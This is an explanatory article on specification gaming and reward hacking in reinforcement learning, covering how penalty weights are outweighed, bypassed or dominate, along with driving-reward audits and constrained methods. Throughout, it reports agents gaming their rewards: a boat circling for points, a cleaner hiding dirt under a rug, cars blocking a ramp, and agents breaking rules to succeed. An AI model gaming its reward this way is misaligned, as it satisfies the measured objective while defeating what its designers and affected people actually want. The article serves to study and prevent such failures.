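# Specification gaming when penalty terms compete with other rewards

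## What an auxiliary penalty is and how it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. An auxiliary penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from that score to discourage something, such as a collision, damage to the surroundings or an overlong answer. Designers use these penalties in robotics, simulated driving and language model training. Training favours whatever raises the total score, so it will still favour the discouraged behaviour if that behaviour gains more reward than the penalty removes, or if the program can lower the measured penalty while the harm continues.

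### Reward, return and the weighted sum

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy gives an action, or a probability for each available action, for every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Training pushes the agent towards policies with a high expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return.

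With a penalty, the standard form of the reward is a weighted sum:

training reward = task reward − λ × cost

The task reward is given for doing the main job. The cost is a measured quantity that the designer wants less of, for instance 1 on every step in which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much task reward each unit of cost cancels, so at λ = 0.2, five units of cost cancel one unit of task reward.

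*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses very simple penalties. A simulated car gains 1 for getting within two metres of its destination, and loses 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 each time it leaves the road. Other reward functions have several penalties that conflict. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm must reach a goal among pillars. It loses 0.2 for every step it spends inside a pillar, but it also loses a small amount for every step, so a long detour lowers its reward too. The pillars have no physical body in the simulation, so the arm can pass through one and still reach the goal. The designers allowed this because in early runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy without their added safety term came to collide every time.

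The designer has to choose λ, and the choice affects the agent's behaviour. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the weight on a penalty for flying close to opponents. Higher weights made flight safer but slower. The designers chose 0.01, which kept lap times competitive and race completion above 89%.

Designers often add a penalty to the task reward because an agent can complete its task while doing something unacceptable. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study agents that make phone calls and resolve support tickets for people. Such an agent should not call someone who has declined contact or skip a bank's authentication steps, yet breaking these rules often raises the apparent success rate. When Li and Shi rewarded only the outcome on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, their agents solved the tasks but broke the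 rules in nearly every episode. When they penalized each forbidden action, gave credit for compliant ones, and started training from a few compliant demonstrations, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark of real shell commands, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success there was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without. That difference is within the noise, but both rates are so low that the benchmark is weak evidence of how the penalty affects a capable agent's success.

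### Specification gaming and hackable rewards

The true objective is what the designer wants, and the training reward may express only part of it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many papers call this reward hacking. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

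Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take two reward functions, a proxy that the agent trains on and a true reward, and write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

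In words, there are two policies, π and π′, for which moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward, so the change looks like progress during training.

The paper's illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. This makes the pair of reward functions hackable. Wrong weights can have the same effect even when the proxy includes every room. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy assigns 1 to each. It then ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, although the true values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen is worth only 2, the same proxy is harmless. Similarly, a penalty weight can be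 somewhat wrong without consequence, while a slightly larger error can reverse a ranking that matters.

That tolerance disappears once the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the workshop version of the paper, proves that over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. This is because expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two sums with genuinely different weights increase in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. A penalised reward whose λ differs even slightly from the designer's own exchange rate is therefore hackable, provided task reward and cost can vary independently.

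This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. They write that gameability, their word there for hackability, is "far from a guarantee of gaming", because the bad pair of policies can exist without training ever going near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that compares policies against a threshold set by a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under the base policy, proxy and true reward are correlated; for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A slightly wrong λ will often pass this test. The result depends on the choice of base policy, which whoever applies the test has to justify.

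### Three ways for the weighted sum to go wrong

A penalty is outweighed when the agent incurs it in full because the penalised behaviour earns more than the penalty takes away. The driving reward above allows this. Before discounting, a car that hits another and then reaches its destination scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while a car that never moves scores 0. A drive without collisions scores 1, so the penalty favours avoiding collisions wherever that is possible. But if the car can only reach its destination by colliding once, it scores more by colliding than by standing still. With two collisions the total falls to −0.5, and standing still scores more again. Discounting shrinks the advantage of crashing, because the crash comes before the arrival. At γ = 0.99, crashing still scores more than standing still if the destination is at most 28 steps beyond the crash. These results are calculated from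 the published weights, and the trained cars may rarely face this choice. But if the designer would rather have a parked car than a crash, the training reward and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite order, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense. In a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, the gain from defecting can outweigh a penalty just as the reward for reaching the destination does here.

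An agent bypasses a penalty when it avoids the penalty without removing the harm. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The sensor counts a covered cell as clean. The agent's score is the number of clean-looking cells, which equals 24 minus the number of dirty-looking cells because the bin occupies the remaining cell. In an episode of fixed length, rewarding clean-looking cells is therefore equivalent to subtracting 1 for each dirty-looking cell. Laying a rug removes that penalty in a single action but leaves the dirt in place.

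An auxiliary term can also dominate the reward, so that the agent abandons the task. The clearest cases involve bonuses. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote extra rewards for a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the task reward alone, the agent succeeded only 2.3% of the time. One of the generated functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps in a circle would match a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished about 5% of its episodes.

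The best-known case is an older one from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). A boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the course. Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as a badly designed auxiliary reward, but OpenAI describes them as the game's own score.

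A penalty can also outweigh the other rewards, because the easiest way to avoid it is often to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained on the penalty with no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. The problem can still occur with an outcome reward if the penalty is large enough. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply raised the collision penalty in a task where a robot has to press a button. Under one existing training method, the robot stopped touching the button, and returns fell to near zero. The paper's own method, which first searches for good trajectories and starts learning from those, still produced policies that pressed the button.

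The right fix depends on how the penalty fails. Raising its weight, λ, can help when other rewards outweigh the penalty. If the agent has found a way to bypass the penalty, raising λ makes the problem worse because it increases the benefit of the bypass. If λ is too large, the penalty dominates the other rewards. Sometimes no fixed λ produces the policy the designer wants, and some researchers instead set a limit on the penalized quantity.

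### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

One family of auxiliary terms provably cannot mislead in this way. The proof comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning while still judging the agent by the original task.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the difficulty with a bicycle on a short track. Each move along the track gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal also gets a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so riding forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, making one more loop before heading for the goal always increases the total reward, so the bicycle never arrives. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) saw this in practice when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving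 towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to choose a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and to add only the change in potential. For a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward is

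F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ rises by 3 with each position on the bicycle's track, moving forward still adds the bonus of 3, but moving back now subtracts 3. A loop therefore has a net reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first two shaping rewards, with their discounts, are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, the next pair cancels in the same way, and after T steps only this is left:

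γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the potential of the final state must not depend on the agent's last action, and designers usually set it to zero. The theorem does not cover how quickly the agent learns, which still depends on the choice of Φ (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

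Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added term may lead to a worse policy without further assumptions about the environment. Bahrpeyma clarifies that no other form is safe in all environments but some are safe in particular ones, so the result does not mean that every other form is harmful, as readers sometimes assume.

If a designer writes a crash penalty in this form, the theorem guarantees that crashing will still be part of the best policy if it was before. Suppose Φ is −1 while the car is in a crashed state and 0 otherwise. Entering the crashed state adds −γ to the reward. Leaving it one step later adds 1, which is worth γ after one step of discounting, so the two terms cancel. If the crash ends the episode and the final potential is zero, the agent receives no penalty at all.

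An ordinary penalty is an added reward term that depends on the agent's actions. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows algebraically that such terms do not cancel along the run, so their sum varies with everything the agent does and the best policy may change. A designer adds a penalty to cause that change, because the best policy under the task reward alone does something unacceptable. The proof that shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged therefore cannot apply to a penalty that works. Whether the new best policy is the one the designer wanted depends on the size of λ and on what the cost actually measures.

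## How a penalty is outweighed

Whether an agent gets more reward by incurring a penalty than by avoiding it depends on the size of the penalty, how much reward the penalised behaviour brings and for how long, and how much the discount factor reduces that reward.

### The condition for paying

Compare the best the agent can do while complying with the best it can do while misbehaving, and leave the penalty out of both. Write g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on for the extra reward that misbehaving brings at each step, counting from the step on which the agent incurs the penalty. Paying gives the higher return whenever

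g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … > λ × expected cost

The expected cost is the cost multiplied by the probability that the agent actually incurs it.

Suppose an agent can break down a barrier for a one-off penalty of 20. It then earns 1 point a step for 50 steps, starting at once. If it stays in front of the barrier, it earns nothing. The discounted gain from breaking through is (1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 the gain is about 18.5, less than the penalty, so the best policy is to leave the barrier intact. At γ = 0.99 it is about 39.5, so the best policy is to break the barrier. The gain equals the penalty at roughly γ = 0.955. A designer who raises γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead therefore also makes the penalty too small to deter it, perhaps without noticing.

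Episode length also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain exceeds the penalty once at least 23 steps remain, so the penalty works in a test with 20-step episodes but fails in 50-step episodes. Within one long episode, the best policy breaks the barrier early on but not near the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, length makes no difference, because even an endless stream of single points is worth only 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which equals the penalty.

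The threshold also depends on how likely the penalty is to be applied. If the sensor misses half of all broken barriers, the expected penalty is 10, and the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 now does better by breaking the barrier. To deter the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty must exceed 39.5 if it is always applied, 79 if it is applied half the time, and 395 if it is applied one time in ten. Delay weakens a penalty too. At a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 20 that arrives two steps late is worth about 18 when the agent decides, slightly less than the gain from breaking the barrier.

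Some designers end the episode when the agent does something forbidden. The agent then loses all the reward it would have received afterwards, which adds to the penalty. In some published driving rewards, this loss accounted for nearly all of the deterrent.

### Knox and colleagues' tests of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied similar arithmetic to rewards that other researchers had used to train simulated cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three imaginary trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it arrives safely.

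The preference test checks whether a reward function ranks two of these trips as people would. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so a single metre adds 50,000 times as many points as the worst collision removes. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway collects 501 points and a parked car 0. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these calculations because they considered it an aid to learning and not part of the task, but the trained agent does maximise a discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, steps of a tenth of a second and a speed of 60 km/h, the half-finished drive is still worth about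 160 points, so crashing still scores higher than staying parked.

The CARLA reward encourages a car to drive safely when it can, because a completed drive scores 1,003 points and a crash halfway forfeits about 500 of them. When the car cannot drive safely, in heavy fog for example, the reward still favours setting off.

The two reward functions that passed the preference test went on to a harder one. A person might accept a small risk of a crash in return for getting somewhere, and refuse to drive if the risk were large. Somewhere between lies an indifference point, a probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good. For a reward function it solves

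G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. One reward, for crossing an intersection where other objects can block the view, takes 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for getting across. The totals are −1 for waiting until time runs out, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash, which makes p about 0.83. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would still score better than one that never moved.

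| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrives | Distance per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, since a crash beats parking |
| Roundabout driving | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None, since a crash beats parking |
| Obstructed intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (driving in crowds) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

The table shows four of the nine cases, with one figure corrected. Knox and colleagues' appendix lists −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the formula beside it gives about −2,342, and only the second value is consistent with the 1.02 km they report.

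None of the nine reward functions required a car to travel as far between crashes as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 are estimated to. Under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still be acceptable.

Knox and colleagues say the comparison is rough. They obtained the teenagers' figure by multiplying an ordinary crash rate by 37, and the human statistics cover only crashes reported to the police. Where a paper gave too little information about the length of a route, they assumed one kilometre. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error, and even a generous correction would not make it acceptable for a reward function to rank a guaranteed crash above parking.

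### Newer driving rewards

Researchers still mostly build driving rewards by adding terms together. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found plain sums in most of the work they reviewed and hand-tuned weights in much of the rest. They object that a plain sum sets no priority between safety and progress, so the relative sizes of the terms alone decide any conflict between the two.

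*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives a car 1 for arriving and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. If a crashed car never arrives, it scores −0.75, below the parked car's 0, so the reward passes Knox and colleagues' preference test. Their indifference point for this reward is p = 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, so a car that crashed on 57% of its trips would score as well as one that stayed parked. But the simulator lets cars drive on after a collision. If every crashed car still arrives after a single collision, it scores 0.25 before discounting, so no crash rate makes parking the better choice, although trained cars can still be far safer than the reward requires.

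Two designs keep a penalty from being outweighed by reducing the reward a car can collect despite a violation. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward covers driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole segment scores −5, whatever progress the car made in it, and the car gets no credit for anything that might follow. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the simulator stops an offending vehicle on the spot, so it cannot run a red light and then collect its reward for arriving.

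Both designs prevent a car from profiting from a crash, but it can still raise its expected score by accepting some risk of one. If a cautious segment is worth 4 points and a hasty one is worth 5, but a crash scores −5 instead, the hasty segment has the higher expected score as long as its chance of a crash is below 10%, ignoring what comes after. The size of the penalty therefore still matters, and the indifference test still applies.

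The most direct recent evidence on penalty weights comes from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026). They trained one policy to drive every moving vehicle on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each vehicle had its own randomly drawn weights, which the policy could see, so a single training run included both careful and reckless drivers. A vehicle earned 0.25 for each waypoint and lost λ × (1 + 0.1v) for a collision, where v was its speed in metres per second and λ was between 0 and 1.

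At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is 2λ, so the reward for a single waypoint outweighs it if λ is below 0.125. The recorded crashes fit that estimate fairly well. Vehicles with a collision weight under 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, whereas only about 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle if the weights are independent. The other vehicle's weight made little difference to how often these vehicles crashed.

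The penalty for leaving the road had a clearer threshold. Vehicles with a low weight on this penalty hit the road border more often, but the rate was flat above a weight of 0.25. Sisask and colleagues suggest that vehicles gain little from hitting the border, so a modest penalty already exceeds the gain and a larger one adds nothing. Their simulator also ended a vehicle's drive after such a collision if its weight was 0.5 or more, but that rule cannot explain the pattern because the rate had already levelled off at a much lower weight.

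The results come from the last tenth of one training run, so another run might give different thresholds. Increasing a weight also has limited effect once the penalty outweighs the gain from crashing, because the remaining crashes are mostly a matter of skill. When Sisask and colleagues tested this policy on three CARLA benchmarks with the penalty weights at their maximum, it was still involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles. Other cars caused some of these, for example by hitting it from behind. In others, the policy misjudged a pass or did not yield.

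### Wrong weights and more capable agents

The inequality compares the penalty with the best available gain, which a weak agent may be unable to collect. A penalty that looks adequate in early tests may therefore fail once the agent gets better at its task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the intended reward. For each faulty reward, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

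Four of the nine rewards contained the right terms with the wrong weights:

- In a traffic simulator, where the agent controls some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the others, one reward charged too little for acceleration.
- Another traffic reward charged too little for changing lanes.
- In a model of an epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing each day, and the reward gave too little weight to public health.
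- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river, and the reward charged too little for jerky movement.

Of the four wrong weights, only the one in the lane-change reward led to a fall in the true reward as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call this kind of shift a phase transition, where the agent adopts a qualitatively different policy past some network size and the true reward drops sharply. This agrees with the cleaning robot example in the previous section, where a somewhat wrong weight was harmless until it reversed a ranking that mattered.

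However, one in four may be too low a count. In Riverraid, network size made no difference, but training length did. The faulty and true rewards rose together at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the faulty one kept rising. Pan and colleagues also built a set of policies for testing anomaly detectors. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies. In the two tasks with misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic. These labels are relative and partly a matter of judgement, but they make it hard to call three of the four weights safe.

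The other five rewards replaced a term, left one out, or measured something over too small an area. Four of them led to misaligned behaviour, three with a phase transition. In the best-known case, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp permanently. The highway traffic then never had to slow down, and because it greatly outnumbered the stopped cars, average speed rose even though the average journey became much longer. Adjusting a penalty weight would not remove this error, because the reward has no term for journey time.

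There were few early warning signs, since the faulty reward was usually positively correlated with the true one, even where agents went on to exploit it. This held for trained agents as well as beginners. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies with detectors that measured how far a policy's actions departed from those of a trusted small agent. Each detector did well on some tasks and poorly on others. On at least one task, each rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

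Later researchers have reused these simulations. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent in the epidemic model keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, because its reward leaves out the political cost of a lockdown, which amounts to giving that penalty a weight of zero. In the blood sugar simulation, an agent that doses a diabetic patient with insulin keeps spending low without lowering the risk to the patient's health, because its reward counts spending. Pan and colleagues had set up the same conflict in reverse, with an agent that reduced the health risk but spent more than some patients could afford. These results confirm that the environments reliably produce the failure. They are weaker evidence about slightly wrong weights, which have still been tested in only a handful of cases.

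### When the penalty is too large

A designer could make a penalty very large so that other rewards don't easily outweigh it. Knox and colleagues consider the risk of doing so as an objection to their own indifference test, because a reward that demanded human-level safety from the start might teach the agent never to drive.

Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. A skilled driver that crashes once in a thousand trips averages about 0.9 points a trip, so it should drive. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −49.5. It can improve its score at once by staying parked, but then it gets no practice. A penalty that is right for the driver the designer hopes to end up with is therefore far too large at the start of training. The inaction that Li and Shi observed and the robot in *Trajectory First* that stopped touching its button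 are failures of this general kind.

Knox and colleagues propose choosing a collision weight that reflects an acceptable risk on real roads, then starting training well below it. The designer gradually raises the weight to the chosen value as the agent's driving improves. This guarantees that the full penalty defines the best policy by the end of training, but the agent could still settle into inaction along the way if the weight rises faster than its skill. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule. They also mention good starting policies as another remedy. Other methods extend the idea of a changing weight by adjusting it automatically based on the measured cost.

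For some problems it is possible to calculate how large a penalty needs to be. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider agents that must reach a target without breaking a constraint such as avoiding collisions, and at the lowest cost in time or fuel. The agents receive a reward α for reaching the target, and a violation costs λ and ends the episode. Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward also solves the original problem if three conditions hold:

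- λ is greater than α.
- The weight on time or fuel is small enough that even an expensive successful run costs less than α.
- The reward contains no extra term for getting closer to the target.

A run that breaks the constraint earns α at most once and loses λ, so its total is negative. A run that stands still earns nothing. A run that reaches the target within the constraints has a positive total, so it always scores higher than either.

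The proof assumes that the system has no randomness. This assumption matters because, with α = 1 and λ = 1.1, and ignoring fuel, a gamble that fails 47% of the time still has a positive expected score. In a predictable system, the best policy never has to gamble, but on a road these weights would permit reckless driving. The bound therefore resolves the preference test but not the indifference test.

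Ni and colleagues also warn against going far above the bound, since a very large penalty can make training numerically unstable. Dropping the extra reward term for getting closer to the target leaves the agents with little to guide them early on. They again train the agents gradually, first to reach the target quickly with no constraint, then with the constraint, and only then to save time or fuel. Each stage starts from the policy the previous one produced. In multi-agent simulations, agents trained this way met the constraints more often than those trained with the original reward weights.

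An agent can also respond to penalties by ending the episode early, especially when every step is penalized and a crash ends the episode. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. A person would wait, but the agent may drive into the obstacle because the total penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for a collision. The roundabout reward in the table above has this flaw. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting longer than about ten seconds loses more reward than crashing. The collision penalty is too small relative to the time penalty, and raising the time penalty to make the car hurry would only make it crash sooner.

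In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, the robot arm came to collide every time when a collision ended the episode. This may have been because a quick collision also stopped the penalty for each step. The paper does not establish the cause, and a simple failure to learn would look the same. The designers then let episodes continue after a collision, which removes any advantage in ending early.

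### Checking a reward before training

Designers can spot most of these faults in the numbers before any training. The preference and indifference tests are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. Another is to look for reward terms that encourage a particular way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, when the designer cares about the outcome. They found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers. To check for loopholes, the designer takes a run in which the agent misbehaved, changes it just enough to remove the misbehaviour, and compares the two scores. If the original scores higher, the reward favours the misbehaviour.

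The remaining four checks give warnings but do not prove a fault. Two look for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. Another looks for papers that do not fully describe the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave all these details. As the barrier example shows, nobody can tell whether a penalty will be outweighed without knowing them.

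All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their weights by trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the weights until it behaved well. This catches blatant failures but can miss those that appear only with longer training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones they tuned on. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid runs, longer training turned a harmless weight into a harmful one.

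Abouelazm and colleagues found no other general method for validating driving rewards, and they doubt people can apply this one by hand to anything as complicated as traffic. Someone has to think of the bad trip before comparing its score with that of a good one. The researchers propose software that generates dangerous situations, as a first step towards automating the checks.

A designer who checks the reward thoroughly can still miss a fault that lies in the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, draw this lesson from the boat in CoastRunners, which might never have gone in circles on a track without a lagoon. They also report a case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One group of enemies has shields that grow back, and against them the agents learned to hold off until the shields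 recovered and then attack again. A single hit earned what the designers had intended, but the agents could repeat it for a large gain. The reward looks sensible for winning battles, and a designer would have had to know about the shields to foresee the problem.

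## Constraints in place of fixed weights

Designers rarely know how heavily to weight a penalty against the task reward, but they often know how much of the penalized behavior they can accept, such as one collision per thousand trips. They can write that limit into the problem and let the training algorithm set the weight.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Write J_task(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, and J_cost(π) for its expected total cost. The constrained problem is to

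maximise J_task(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

where d is the largest cost the designer accepts. Many methods work with a single expression instead, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_task(π) − λ × (J_cost(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L, while a separate rule adjusts λ, now called the Lagrange multiplier, to minimize it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ increases. If a policy meets the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the task return. If λ were fixed, λd would be a constant, and L would rank policies exactly as the weighted sum in the earlier sections does.

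The usual rule changes λ after each batch of runs:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the limit is 25 units of cost per run, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.

1. The first batch averages a cost of 45, which is 20 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.20.
2. After some training under that penalty, the next batch averages 35, and λ rises to 0.30.
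3. The third batch averages 20, which is 5 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.25 and the agent can pursue the task a little harder.

If no policy can meet the limit, λ never stops growing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth is a useful warning sign.

They also argue that η is easier to choose than a penalty weight, because a poor weight changes which problem training solves, while a poor η mostly affects how well training solves it. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the fixed weights hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight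 that worked, so the test suggests only that fixed weights take more effort to tune. For some other problems, no fixed weight works, however finely it is tuned.

### A task that no fixed weights can express

The agent from the previous section gains about 39.5 points by breaking a barrier. Suppose the designer can tolerate a broken barrier in one run out of ten. With any penalty below 39.5, the best policy breaks the barrier in every run, and with any penalty above 39.5 it never does. At exactly 39.5, breaking the barrier and leaving it intact score the same, so the agent has no incentive to favour one run in ten over any other rate.

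Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which this matters for an ordinary task. An agent moves between a central location R0 and two regions, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. (A minimum for time in R1 is the same as a limit of two thirds on time spent elsewhere, so this is still a constrained problem of the kind above.)

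The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The two requirements take up two thirds of the time, so at most a third is left for R0.

If fixed weights replace the requirements, each step earns 1 at R0, λ₁ in R1, and λ₂ in R2.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Time at R0 | Time in R1 | Time in R2 |
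|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both below 1 and equal | Return to R0 every other step | 1/2 | R1 and R2 share the other half | |
| λ₁ above 1 and larger than λ₂ | Stay in R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both above 1 and equal | Stay in whichever region comes first | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Any | Any | Any |

The cases where λ₂ is larger are the same with the two regions swapped. If λ₁ is exactly 1 and λ₂ is smaller, the agent has no reason to visit R2. In every row but the last, at least one region gets less than a third of the agent's time in any given run. In the last row, all policies are equally good, including the coin-tossing policy and one that never leaves R1.

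This task is difficult for fixed weights because it needs a mixture of behaviours. Under fixed weights, there is always a best policy that makes a single choice in each state. A mixture can match that policy only if its behaviours are equally good, and then the weights don't determine their proportions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems often have solutions that randomise. They give a theoretical reason for this but don't count how often it happens in practice.

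### Why the multiplier keeps moving

Ordinary multiplier methods find the right multipliers here, in a sense. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 1/3, which is the time at R0 under the best policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that these two values always agree in constrained reinforcement learning of this kind. But at these multipliers the Lagrangian equals 1/3 for every policy, so knowing them does not help the designer find the best one.

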